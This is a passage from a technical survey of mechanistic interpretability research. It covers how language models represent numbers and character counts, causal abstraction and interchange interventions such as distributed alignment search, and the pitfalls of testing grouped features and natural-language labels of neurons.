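For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the real state and did better than principal components with the same number of dimensions. PCA keeps the directions in which the state varies most, which are evidently not quite the ones that matter most for adding. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no useful effect, so the result doesn't come from the formula's flexibility. Removing the helix's directions from the state hurt performance about as much as removing the whole state. These tests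 are good evidence against the by-product objection for the numbers that go into a sum.

The account of how the model adds them has four steps, which Kantamneni and Tegmark call the Clock algorithm, after the similar method in Nanda's small network:

1. GPT-J represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
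3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with some help from attention heads, use this new helix to raise the logit of the answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that when GPT-J added two numbers, a and b, patching the 20 most important of its 448 attention heads had 84% of the effect of patching them all. In some layers, a helix for a + b with only nine parameters reproduced the effect of the last token's state better than 27 principal components did. The researchers also fitted waves with the helix's periods to the inputs of individual influential neurons.

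The third step is the weakest part, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the neurons turn the helices for a and b into a helix for the sum. They suspect that the neurons use trigonometric identities like the one in Nanda's network, but many methods could produce the same output from the same inputs. The helix also did worse than principal components on division, on multiplication by 1.5 and on the small equation, so the model probably represents numbers in other ways too.

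### Ten features along one curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), first published by Anthropic in October 2025, found that features and geometry described the same object in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The study examined how the model predicts when to start a new line in fixed-width text. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The word "tin" still fits with its space, but "aluminum" would bring the line to 51. The model receives only tokens, so it has to count the characters in the current line, infer the limit from earlier lines and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

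Gurnee and colleagues began with an attribution graph in which features for the current position in the line and for the width of the previous line together activated features for the distance to the limit. One position feature was active at about 35–55 characters and another at about 45–65. A wider search found ten position features, with ranges that grow longer toward the end of a line. At most positions two of them are active at once, and their relative strength gives the position more precisely than either range alone.

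The researchers averaged the model's state for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variation among these averages, which lie along a twisting curve, a kind of manifold. The ten features are spaced along this curve, and combining neighboring features reproduces it closely, apart from slight kinks. So the ten features, which a clustering program might treat as a family, each mark part of the range of one continuous quantity.

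This differs from the days of the week, for which Gupta and colleagues found that positions between two days have little meaning. It also shows the limits of a linear classifier, because a straight-line fit predicted the count very well (an R² of 0.985) even though the model stores it along a curve. Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise, since a single dimension would make nearby counts too hard to tell apart and a separate dimension for each of 150 counts would take up too much room.

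The geometry also simplifies the later steps. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width at a certain offset. The match is strongest when the number of characters left falls within a particular range, and several heads with different offsets give a more precise estimate. The model represents the characters left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a straight line can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

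Two interventions support the claim that the model uses the curve. When Gurnee and colleagues removed its main directions from an early layer, the model's predictions became much worse where a new line should start and changed little elsewhere. They then changed the count itself, in the example with 42 characters, by computing

new state = old state − average state at 42 + average state at c

for other counts c. They applied the change at the last two tokens in three early layers, and changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to alter whether the model started a new line. They also found character sequences that disrupt the counting, which they compare to visual illusions.

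The first intervention would be less convincing for most concepts. Because of superposition, the directions that PCA finds may also carry unrelated features, and removing the directions would damage those features too. Gurnee and colleagues think this is less of a problem for the count, which is active on nearly every token and so leaves less room for other features to share its directions.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the many small features and connections in an attribution graph as a "complexity tax" that a geometric description can reduce. But the geometric analysis took a lot of researchers' time, and it works best for quantities that someone can already name and measure, such as a character count. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study the task with classifiers and patching alone and made little progress. They had trained the classifiers on quantities that the model doesn't represent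 cleanly, and they identified the right ones only after looking at the features in the graph.

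## Testing a summary with interchange interventions

Ablating or steering a group of units can show that the group affects the output. The claim in a summary is usually stronger. It is that the group holds one particular piece of information, such as which state contains Dallas, and that the rest of the model uses this information in a particular way. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a claim is true, and an interchange intervention is the experiment that tests it. The experiment is activation patching with the added condition that the answer must change exactly as the summary predicts. Unlike most steering, it uses only activations that the model produces on some input.

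### A detailed model, a simple model and a map

In this theory, a causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. Both a neural network and a short algorithm fit this definition. In the network, each neuron is a variable, and the rules come from the weights. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The simple causal model first computes s = x + y and then s + z. The hypothesis is that some location in the network holds s.

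On the input (1, 2, 3), the simple model gives 6. If a researcher sets s to 9, its value on (4, 5, 6), the simple model gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then runs the network on (1, 2, 3), but replaces the vector at the suspected location with the one from (4, 5, 6). If the network also answers 12, the location behaves like s on this pair of inputs. A linear classifier couldn't establish this, because it might find s in a location that later layers ignore, where swapping the vector would leave the answer at 6.

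Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) give the general definition in *Causal Abstraction*. A map links each variable of the simple model to its own, non-overlapping set of units and specifies which activations correspond to each value of the variable. Every such map amounts to three steps: dropping some units, merging others into groups, and merging each group's possible states into a few values. A supernode diagram does the same when it drops hundreds of features, merges the rest, and treats one group as simply "Texas".

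The summary is exact if intervening and then summarizing always gives the same result as summarizing and then intervening. In a slightly simplified form of the equation that Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) use in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, this means that

τ(N(b, i)) = A(b, ω(i))

for every input b and every intervention i that the map covers. N(b, i) is the full state of the network on b after the intervention, and τ translates that state into values of the simple model's variables. On the right, ω translates the intervention itself, and A(b, ω(i)) is the state of the simple model after it.

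Large networks rarely meet this condition exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = swaps after which the network and the simple model give the same answer / all swaps tested

In an early application to language, Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "not". A network based on the transformer BERT reached 88% accuracy, and an older kind of network reached 46%. Using interchange interventions, the researchers found that the BERT network partly followed a simple model that works through the sentences phrase by phrase. They found no such structure in the older network.

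### Removing the carry from 36 + 59

The method children learn for adding two-digit numbers is a natural simple model. It has a carry variable, which is 1 if the last digits add up to 10 or more and 0 otherwise. For 36 + 59, the last digits add up to 15, so the answer ends in 5 and the carry is 1. The tens digit is 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so the answer is 95.

The carry in 21 + 14 is 0. If we put this 0 into the calculation for 36 + 59, the tens become 3 + 5 + 0 = 8 and the last digit stays 5, so the simple model gives 85. To test whether a group of units in a language model holds the carry, a researcher runs the model on 36 + 59 but replaces that group's activations with those from 21 + 14.

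| Answer after the swap | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| 85 | The group acts like the carry on this pair |
| 95 | The group doesn't hold the carry, or other units hold a copy |
| 35 | The group holds the whole answer, or at least the tens digit |
| Something else | The swap disrupted the model, or the model adds in another way |

One correct prediction proves little. Both 95 and 35 end in 5, so this pair can't show whether the group also holds the last digit. Taking the activations from 21 + 12 = 33 would test this, because the simple model still predicts 85, while a group that also held the last digit would give 83. Activations from 47 + 18 = 65 provide another useful test. The carry is 1, so the answer should stay at 95, and any change means that the group holds something besides the carry. But a group that has no effect on the answer would also pass this test, so a good set of pairs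 needs some that should change the answer and some that shouldn't.

A miss is harder to interpret than a hit because the carry could be in other units or another layer, the tested units could hold only part of it, or the language model might not compute a carry at all. Misses are evidence against the simple model only after a thorough search for the right units.

### Finding a variable that many units share

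Superposition may spread the carry over many neurons that also do other things, in which case no set of whole neurons holds the carry and nothing else. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore looks for directions in the model's state and swaps only the part of the state that lies along them:

new state = h_b + R Rᵀ (h_s − h_b)

Here h_b is the state on the base input (36 + 59), h_s is the state on the source input (21 + 14), and the columns of R are k perpendicular directions of length 1.

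Suppose the state has only two coordinates, and the carry lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8). If h_b is (5, 5) and h_s is (0, 5), their positions along this direction are 7 and 4. The swap moves the base state by −3 in this direction, to (3.2, 2.6). This changes both coordinates, but the state's position changes only along the carry direction, from 7 to 4. Its position along the perpendicular direction is still 1.

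DAS finds R by gradient descent, adjusting the directions until the network's answers after the swaps match the simple model's as closely as possible. The researcher chooses the layer, the token and the number of directions. A later version, boundless DAS, also learns the number of directions.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared DAS with other ways of finding variables. One task was answering multiple-choice questions, for which the simple model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. The researchers moved the right option and changed the letters so that they could tell whether a swap had transferred the position or the letter. The table gives IIA for Llama-3.1 8B as an average over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

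| Part of the state swapped | Position of the right option | Carry in two-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 77% (91%) | 54% (65%) |
| Selected coordinates | 66% (73%) | 47% (58%) |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 58% (65%) | 38% (55%) |
| Whole state at one token | 46% (68%) | 35% (45%) |

Causal abstraction succeeded for the position variable in a fairly large model. Sparse-autoencoder features did no better than the plain coordinates of the state, which is less encouraging for summaries built from those features.

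The carry did much worse, and even its 65% score overstates the evidence for a carry variable. Half of the test pairs are random. In about half of those, both problems have the same carry, so the answer should stay the same, and a swap with no effect would therefore score about 25% overall. In the other half of the test pairs, the source has a different carry but the same tens digits, for example 11 + 71 as the source for 17 + 75. Without its carry, 17 + 75 gives 82, which is also the correct answer to 11 + 71. If all these pairs work the same way, copying the source's whole answer would score about 50% overall without any carry variable. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, DAS reached 35% at best, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance. They suggest that Llama did better because it processes each number as a single token.

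They offer two explanations for the weak results. The models may represent the carry in a way that linear directions can't capture, or they may have no carry variable. The second explanation would fit the attribution graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the approximate path and the last-digit path together give 95 without needing a single yes-or-no variable to record the carry.

### One variable for each class of rule

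A bag of heuristics also needs a simple model before anyone can test it this way. The obvious choice has one variable for each class of rule, such as the range of the result, its parity and its last digit. The output adds up their votes:

score(w) = g₁(v₁, w) + g₂(v₂, w) + …

where v₁ is the value of the first variable, for example "150 to 180", and g₁(v₁, w) is how much this value adds to the score of answer w.

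In the invented vote on 226 − 68, four rules favored 158 (two ranges, "even" and "ends in 8"). If we take the parity and last digit from 84 − 21 = 63 instead, the rules become "odd" and "ends in 3", the two ranges stay the same, and 153 is the only number with four votes. A researcher could test this prediction by swapping the activations of the neurons behind those two rules. If we swap only the last digit, "ends in 3" conflicts with "even", and 153 ties with 158 and several other even numbers. The simple model then can't predict a single answer unless it also specifies how much each rule counts. A list of labels doesn't contain that information, which is one reason the arithmetic heuristics are easier to test by ablation.

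Overlapping labels cause a second problem. Each unit in the map can belong to only one variable, but the arithmetic neurons in Llama-3-8B have nearly four labels each by Naganna and colleagues' counts. Swapping all the neurons labeled "ends in 8" would also swap some of the information about the range. A researcher could merge rule classes that share many neurons, which would make the summary vaguer, or use DAS to look for directions within the labeled neurons.

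The closest existing test is the digit swap by Baeumel and colleagues, which in effect used a simple model with one variable per digit. That model predicted the answer in roughly a third to two thirds of cases. Rule classes would be finer than digits and probably harder to separate.

IIA is also a poor measure for a simple model that adds up the contributions of rules, because it depends only on the top answer. If a rule contributes half as much as the simple model predicts, the top answer may not change. Mueller and colleagues avoided this problem on another task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Four attention heads make the repeated name less likely. The simple model for these heads has one variable for which name is repeated and another for where it appears, and it adds the effects of the two variables to predict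 the gap between the two names' logits.

They scored each swap by the squared error of that prediction. With DAS, the average was 2.20 for the position and 2.08 for the name, which corresponds to a typical error of about 1.5 logits. Swapping whole heads gave 2.45 and 2.82, respectively. The same measure would work for a bag of heuristics, although an arithmetic model would need dozens of variables instead of two. Swapping two variables at once would test whether their effects add up.

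### Different simple models for different inputs

If 70% of swaps work, the simple model could be right about most inputs, or it could be a misleading description that often happens to predict the right answer. Pîslar and colleagues study such partial successes by looking for groups of inputs on which different simple models work well.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, until it made no mistakes. They then used distributed alignment search (DAS) to test how well several simple causal models described the network at each layer. Up to layer 4, the network held X, Y and Z separately, and by layer 11 it held only the total. In between, no informative model fit well. Among the models with a partial sum, the one with X + Y fit best, probably because the network can use X when it processes Y but can't yet use Z. A model with the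 single variable X + Y + Z fit perfectly at every layer, but it's trivial because it doesn't describe any intermediate step.

A combined model uses one simple model for some inputs and another for others. Pîslar and colleagues build it like this:

1. For each simple model, they test swaps in both directions between every two inputs.
2. They choose a minimum accuracy, such as 95%.
3. For each simple model, they start with the inputs that have the most successful swaps, and add inputs for as long as the average accuracy within the set stays high enough.
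4. They keep the simple model with the largest set, remove its inputs, and repeat. Any inputs left at the end get the trivial model.

Coverage is the share of inputs with an informative model, and it usually falls as the required accuracy rises. At layer 7 of the addition network, combined models covered more inputs than single ones when the required accuracy was 90% or more. The gain was clearer on a second task with 64 logical expressions. When the required accuracy was 100%, the single models tested each covered at most half of the expressions, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When it was 80%, single models covered every expression, so combining them added nothing.

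The idea suits a bag of heuristics, where different prompts depend on different rules. But the procedure assigns inputs to a model because their swaps succeeded, so adding more candidate models can raise coverage but never lower it. It also measures accuracy only on swaps between inputs in the same set. The result is a list of inputs, with no rule for deciding which simple model applies to a new input. A stronger test would be to state such a rule in advance, for example that the network adds X and Y first when X is small, and then check it on inputs that weren't used to choose the rule.

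### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS uses a linear map, but the theory also allows nonlinear ones. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map is unrestricted, almost any algorithm counts as an abstraction of almost any network that solves the same task. The main assumptions are that each layer's state identifies the input and that, for every possible answer, each layer has some state that leads to it. The proof also requires a countable set of inputs and a network with enough units in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

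Such a map could exist because each state identifies its input. A flexible map can determine which two inputs a swap has combined, calculate the algorithm's answer for them, and select a state that makes the network give that answer. The swaps always succeed because the map itself carries out the whole algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues showed experimentally that training can find such maps. They used a name task like the one above and a simple algorithm whose one variable records the order of the names. Their nonlinear map reached 100% IIA on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. It also matched the algorithm to trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, although these never learn the task. Linear maps scored nearly 100% only on the fully trained model, and their scores during training roughly followed the model's accuracy.

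The main reply is that a map that memorizes its inputs should fail on new ones. When Sutter and colleagues tested their map on names it hadn't seen in training, IIA was low. For the carry, a researcher could learn the map on some combinations of last digits and test it on others. An untrained network with random weights is another good control, since a method that finds a carry there can't be trusted when it finds one in a trained network. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect linear representations. In other cases, they see no principled way to decide how much flexibility is too much.

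A linear map can handle some curved representations. The number helix in GPT-J, for example, lies in a nine-dimensional space, so swapping that whole space would move the model from one number to another. Still, researchers have a strong incentive to use more flexible maps. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a competition based on the MIB benchmark, reports that nonlinear methods substantially improved the scores for finding variables. The proof by Sutter and colleagues makes it hard to know how much of such a gain comes from the map itself. The hidden test set for the benchmark's name task contains new names, which guards against memorization.

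### Effects that come from the swap itself

Linear maps can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network in which a swap seems to find a variable in the wrong place. One set of values that produces the effect is:

| Hidden unit | Activation on input x | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | x | 0 |
| h₂ | 0 | 2 |
| h₃ | x | 1 |

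The output is always x, and it comes entirely from h₃. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But swapping along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ has the same effect. The two states differ by 4 in h₁, and the swap spreads this difference over both units, adding 2 to each. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap takes information from h₁, which has no influence on the output, and acts through the dormant path, h₂, which is always 0 in normal use.

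Makelov and colleagues suggest two checks. The first is to remove the part of the direction that can't affect the output and swap along what remains. Here that leaves h₂, which is 0 on both inputs, so the effect disappears. The second is to measure how much the model's states normally vary along the part that does affect the output. If they hardly vary, the path is probably dormant. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a swap can be valid even if it uses directions that later layers ignore. This is reasonable, since a real variable could lie partly along such directions, but it doesn't justify the swap in a case like this one, where the effect disappears without them.

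*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem can occur without a dormant path. In its thought experiment, one direction in a language model encodes whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, and a separate direction determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. The model never uses gender to choose the verb's form. Gender is −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", and number is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. Swapping the component along the diagonal between these directions from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" adds 3 to both gender and number. Number rises from −1 to +2, and the model continues with "are". A researcher would conclude that the subject's gender controls the verb, even though the swap created that link.

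Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They found such features with linear maps in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, and conclude that high IIA is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful summary. The same problem could affect a test for the carry, because language models can have directions that add a constant to the result of a calculation. If one direction separates problems with a carry from those without, and another lowers the answer by 10, DAS could combine them and produce 85 from 36 + 59. A hit would then be possible even in a model that has no carry.

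Swapping a learned part of the state can also change the output more than swapping the whole state does. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If swapping the whole state moves the output by 4 and swapping one part moves it by 9, swapping the rest must move it by about −5. The part's large effect may only mean that DAS has left out parts of the state that move the output in the opposite direction.

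Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how far a swap moved Qwen2.5-0.5B from "great" toward "terrible" on film reviews. Swapping a single direction just before the output, learned by distributed alignment search (DAS), had three times the effect of replacing the whole review. In six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. The usual training objective for DAS keeps rewarding a larger effect. When they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input instead, the swap came close to that effect in tests on fourteen models.

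One recommendation is to report the effect of swapping the whole state at the same place, since that swap requires no training. This works when the simple model predicts the source input's own answer, as it does for the reviews. It's less useful for the carry, where swapping the whole state would push the answer toward 35 instead of 85.

Summaries with fixed groups of neurons have an advantage here, because swapping whole neurons can't combine unrelated directions. In the tiny network, a full swap of h₁ and h₂ sets them to 5 and 0, and the output stays at 1. In the grammar example, a full swap of gender and number changes the gender but leaves the verb singular. But whole neurons may miss a variable that the network spreads over many of them. In Sutter, Minder and colleagues' experiments, maps restricted to whole neurons generally had the lowest IIA. So if neurons labeled "ends in 8" pass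 an interchange test, that is stronger evidence than an equally high score from a learned direction, but if they fail, the network could still contain the rule.

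## What is lost when units are merged

An interchange test treats a group of units as one object, so it can't show what was lost when the units were grouped. A summary can leave units out of every group, ignore differences between a group's members, let opposite effects cancel in an average, or use a label that is vaguer than the mechanism. Each loss needs its own measurement. Addition is the hardest case because the model spreads the work over so many units.

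### Units outside every group

The simplest measure is the share of units that end up in a group. Patel and colleagues ran their description-based program on 100 questions about capitals, using two kinds of graph for Gemma 2 2B. It grouped 60.2% of the transcoder features but only 21.6% of the plain MLP neurons. The researchers suggest that many neurons don't stand for a clean concept. A whole step of the explanation can be lost. For the question about the capital of the state containing Burlington, the transcoder version has a "Vermont" group, but the neuron version doesn't.

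A count treats every unit as equally important, so it also helps to measure how much behavior survives without the ungrouped units. Dunefsky and colleagues did something similar for one MLP layer, ranking the transcoder's features by how much their activations vary, keeping the top k and setting the rest to zero. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance on the task, and they needed many more neurons to match it. But performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature, which raised all tokens about equally. Including more units can therefore make a summary less accurate, and a score at a single cutoff may be misleading.

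### Members that differ or cancel

Suppose neuron A has activations of 4, 4 and 0 on the sums 18 + 24, 10 + 10 and 17 + 24, and neuron B has activations of 4, 0 and 4. A might respond to even results and B to results near 42. Both have the same activation on 18 + 24, so a program that groups units on that prompt alone could easily merge them. Their average activations are 4, 2 and 2, which are correct for both neurons on 18 + 24 but off by 2 for each neuron on the other sums. Replacing each neuron's activations with these averages loses three quarters of the variance over the three sums.

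Merging units can hide effects that cancel out. Suppose two members of a group affect the logit of the same answer, and one adds 3 while the other subtracts 3. The group's total and average effects are both zero, so it appears to do nothing, even when the whole group is removed or doubled. Yet removing only the first member would make the answer about 20 times less likely relative to the other answers, and removing only the second would make it about 20 times more likely.

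A simple check compares the size of the sum with the sum of the sizes:

cancellation = 1 − |c₁ + c₂ + …| / (|c₁| + |c₂| + …)

where each c is one member's contribution to the logit. The result is 1 for +3 and −3, 0.5 for +3 and −1, and 0 when all members push in the same direction.

The risk exists in *ADAG* because the program averages the members' profiles before it describes a group. Arora and colleagues' check for opposing pairs counts only those that disagree on every candidate answer, so it misses a pair that disagrees on four out of five. The result also depends on details of the clustering. With 64 groups for the capitals questions, their chosen method left practically no opposing pairs, but the share rose to 11.7% when they used the same similarities and skipped the normalization step in spectral clustering.

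### 256 groups for addition

Arora and colleagues also ran the program on 10,000 two-digit sums in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and asked for 256 groups. They mapped each group's attribution scores, with one addend on each axis. The group labeled "sums near 42" is active mainly when the sum is around 40 or 140, so its label leaves out the sums around 140. Activity that repeats after 100 would fit the helix in GPT-J, which has a component with that period. The group labeled "correct even operand sums" is active when the sum is even. These maps resemble the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found, but Arora and colleagues did not have to list rule types first.

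For 18 + 24, Arora and colleagues tested each of the 57 groups in the prompt's circuit by setting it to zero and, separately, doubling it. The top answer was always 42, but the probabilities changed, as these examples from *ADAG* show.

| Group | 42 after removal | 18 after removal | Other answers above 1% after removal | 42 after doubling | 18 after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct large addition | 70.3% | 29.3% | None | 98.8% | 0.9% |
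| Correct even sums | 74.2% | 16.6% | 40 (7.8%) | 93.0% | 6.7% |
| First operand echo | 75.4% | 24.4% | None | 99.6% | 0.3% |
| Correct even operand sums | 81.2% | 14.1% | 41 (2.8%), 43 (1.5%) | 93.0% | 6.7% |
| Sums near 42 | 93.8% | 5.3% | None | 89.1% | 10.6% |
| Sums near 142 | 98.4% | 1.4% | None | 75.0% | 24.4% |

For 46 of the 57 groups, removal left the probability of the answer 42 between 89% and 96%. Without intervention, the model therefore probably assigns about 92% to 42 and most of the rest to 18, the first number in the prompt.

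The small shifts in probability are more informative about the labels than the unchanged answer is. Removing "correct even operand sums" moves some probability to 41 and 43, as expected from losing a rule about even results. Removing "correct even sums" moves some to 40, which is also even, so that group may help separate 42 from other even numbers. The label "first operand echo" seems to have the wrong sign on this prompt. It implies that the group makes the model repeat 18, but 18 becomes more likely when the group is removed and almost disappears when the group is doubled.

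### Why no single group changed the answer

If dozens of groups support 42, redundancy predicts that removing one will usually leave the top answer unchanged. The probability of 42 is 92.2% and that of 18 is 7.6%, so the odds of 42 over 18 are about 12 to 1. Removing "correct large addition" cuts them to 2.4 to 1. That is a large effect for one group out of 57, but a group would have to cut the odds by more than a factor of 12 to change the answer. In the capitals circuit, removing one group changed "Austin" to "Texas", presumably because fewer units carry that step. Doubling is an even weaker test here, since doubling a group that supports 42 only increases 42's lead.

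The result is consistent with the groups but gives them little support. If the program had divided the neurons at random, removing one group would probably also have left the answer at 42. Arora and colleagues don't report a comparison with random groups on this task.

We would learn more by removing several groups together. Removing "first operand echo" cuts the odds by a factor of about four, and removing "correct large addition" cuts them by about five. If their effects on the logits add, removing both would cut the odds by a factor of about 20, and the model would answer 18. A smaller drop would suggest that the two groups work along the same path, so that removing one already disables much of the other. A larger drop would suggest that each group compensates when only the other is removed. As with the knockouts of heuristic neurons, the control should be to remove equally active neurons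 whose labels don't fit the prompt.

Joint removal can also reveal that a model doesn't rely on a readable part. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes an experiment at the scale of GPT-2 in which researchers replaced attention heads with small programs, then trained the model further to repair the damage. The repaired model reproduced the target behavior exactly. But removing the programs together didn't change its decisions on the task, so the rest of the model could evidently make those decisions without them.

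### Groups that fit together but explain little

Patel and colleagues tested their program on about 200 additions of two- and three-digit numbers. The program's groups included "plus sign", "year digits" and "digits and currency". A language model then sorted the names of all 1,885 supernodes by what they described.

| Kind of name | Supernodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A token on the surface of the prompt | 1,228 | 65% |
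| Saying a number | 542 | 29% |
| A step in the arithmetic | 12 | 0.6% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |

The same groups did well on the standard tests of coherence. On 20 of these graphs, a judge matched features to groups 87% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It was less successful at matching texts to groups, which it did correctly 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. If a group contains five features that respond to the digit 4, a judge can easily recognize a sixth. But "digit 4" doesn't describe what the model does with the 4, such as adding it to another digit or using it to estimate the size of the result. A high detection score shows that the members resemble each other, but they can do so even if the group explains nothing. Patel and colleagues draw much the same conclusion.

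Some of the vagueness probably arises before the features are grouped. The program describes each feature from a few texts that activate it, and ordinary text contains many more dates and prices than sums, so a feature that helps add two digits can look like a feature for "numbers". Ameisen and colleagues made the same kind of mistake until they checked their features on a full grid of sums.

The low count of arithmetic steps may also make the program look slightly worse than it is. Patel and colleagues were looking for the separate paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for the last digit and the rough size of a sum. Gemma writes one digit at a time, so it doesn't need the last digit yet when it writes the 5 of 519 for 114 + 405. It still has to work out the leading digit, but almost none of the names describe how.

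The maps in *ADAG* give its addition groups more content, but some of the labels are just as vague. Four groups in the circuit for 18 + 24 share the label "not[correct sums]", so a reader can't tell from the labels how they differ. The instructions called for labels of one to three words, so the format caused part of this loss. Longer descriptions could be more precise, but 57 of them would make a poorer summary.

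The gap between identifying something and explaining it also exists outside groups. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses a method from Anthropic that turns a model's internal state at one token and one layer into a few fragments of English. A second network then rebuilds the state from the text, and training rewards a close match. For three Claude models, the rebuilt states captured about 60–80% of the variance. Šekrst and Geld argue that the text can succeed even if it misdescribes what the state does, because it only needs enough information to identify the state. To show what the state does, they want an independent intervention, such as the swap of Texas for California.

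### Replacing activations with what the labels predict

In a stricter test, researchers replace each grouped unit's activation with the value that its group's label predicts, run the rest of the model as usual, and measure how often the model still gets the right answer. Making the replacement in stages lets them measure the loss from each stage separately.

| Run | Change | What a further drop in accuracy measures |
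|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | – |
| 2 | Fix the units outside every group at their average activations | Units left out |
| 3 | Also set each member's activation from its group's average | Differences between members |
| 4 | Set each member's activation from the group's label instead | Vague or wrong labels |

If accuracy is 80% in run 2, 60% in run 3 and 30% in run 4, the labels are a bigger problem than the grouping. Repeating the test with 8, 16, 64 and 256 groups would show how much detail a useful summary needs. Every member keeps its own output vector, so these runs don't measure cancellation. The check on opposite contributions is still necessary. Neither Arora and colleagues nor Patel and colleagues report such a test of their groups.

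Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces an activation with the one from another input that the explanation treats as equivalent, so it doesn't require predicting exact numbers. For a group labeled "sums near 42", a researcher could run 18 + 24 with the group's activations from 30 + 11. If the label contains everything that matters about the group, the model should still answer 42.

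The scale of predicted activations matters, but label scores often use correlation, as in *ADAG*, and predictions that are all twice the true values still have a perfect correlation of 1. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) therefore proposes a second score, which rescales the predictions to match the neuron, puts them into the network, and measures how much the output changes. The paper also describes a neuron that responds to snow and skiing when strongly active and to dog-like animals when weakly active. A label based on the strongest cases would miss the second role, so information can be lost even when a label covers only one unit.

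In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran the substitution test on ordinary text, labeling each feature separately without grouping. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 features on one MLP layer of the small model Pythia 160M. Llama 3 8B read each feature's label and a passage of text, and rated how active the feature should be on the last token. Paulo and Belrose adjusted the ratings to match each feature's usual range of activations, kept the 32 highest, and put them into the model.

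The labels were of very little use. With all the features replaced, Pythia predicted text about as badly as when the researchers set the transcoder's output to zero. It performed as well as a version trained on only 10–15% of the data, compared with 25% when the transcoder kept its real activations. Replacing a random selection of features worsened predictions more than setting them to zero.

The main problem was false positives. When a feature was off, its label led to the right prediction only about 80% of the time. Only 32 features should be active at once, but a 20% error rate would wrongly switch on about 6,500 others, and even a 1% rate would switch on more than 300. A label therefore has to describe when a unit is inactive as well as when it is active. Adjusting the ratings removed many of the false positives but also switched off features that should have been active.

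Precision and recall can measure how vague a label is. Precision is the share of the inputs covered by the label that activate the unit, and recall is the share of the unit's activating inputs that the label covers. The label "numbers" could have perfect recall on addition but low precision. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies both measures to 300 labels that had already scored at least 0.8 on correlation. A single label for a whole group would probably have even lower precision, because it would imply that every member is active at the same time.

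### Better results with formulas and programs

Exact rules can do much better than short phrases. Singh and colleagues fitted decision trees in OthelloGPT that could replace many neurons at once while the model continued to predict legal moves. For addition, the closest result is from Kantamneni and Tegmark, who selected 4,587 neurons in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, and fixed all the others at their averages. The model still completed 80% of the prompts.

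They then replaced the input to each selected neuron's nonlinear function with a formula, a sum of straight lines and waves in a, b and a + b, where the waves have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. With the formulas, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real values. So leaving out 99% of the neurons and describing each of the rest with a formula reduced performance noticeably but moderately.

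Each neuron has its own 27 fitted numbers (3 slopes, 12 wave heights and 12 shifts), for about 124,000 across all neurons, so this isn't yet a short summary. The count is a rough measure of description length, the amount of information needed to write the explanation down. To measure how much accuracy merging loses, researchers could make neurons with similar formulas share one set of numbers and plot accuracy against the number of sets. Nanda and colleagues' small network suggests that a few frequencies might be enough, but GPT-J's neurons mix several periods and could need many more sets.

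Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) plotted such a curve in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, but for attention heads instead of MLP units. They showed a language model where each head attends and had it write a short Python program to reproduce the pattern from the text alone. They then replaced growing numbers of heads with their programs, starting with the best fits. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by as little as 16% on average. Performance on question answering didn't fall significantly until they had replaced more than 30–40% of the heads.

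The programs also show that merging can work. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was one that the language model had written for a different head, so many heads can share a description. The choice of description still matters, since replacing only 5–10% of the heads with programs from the wrong category raised perplexity by more than 1,000%.

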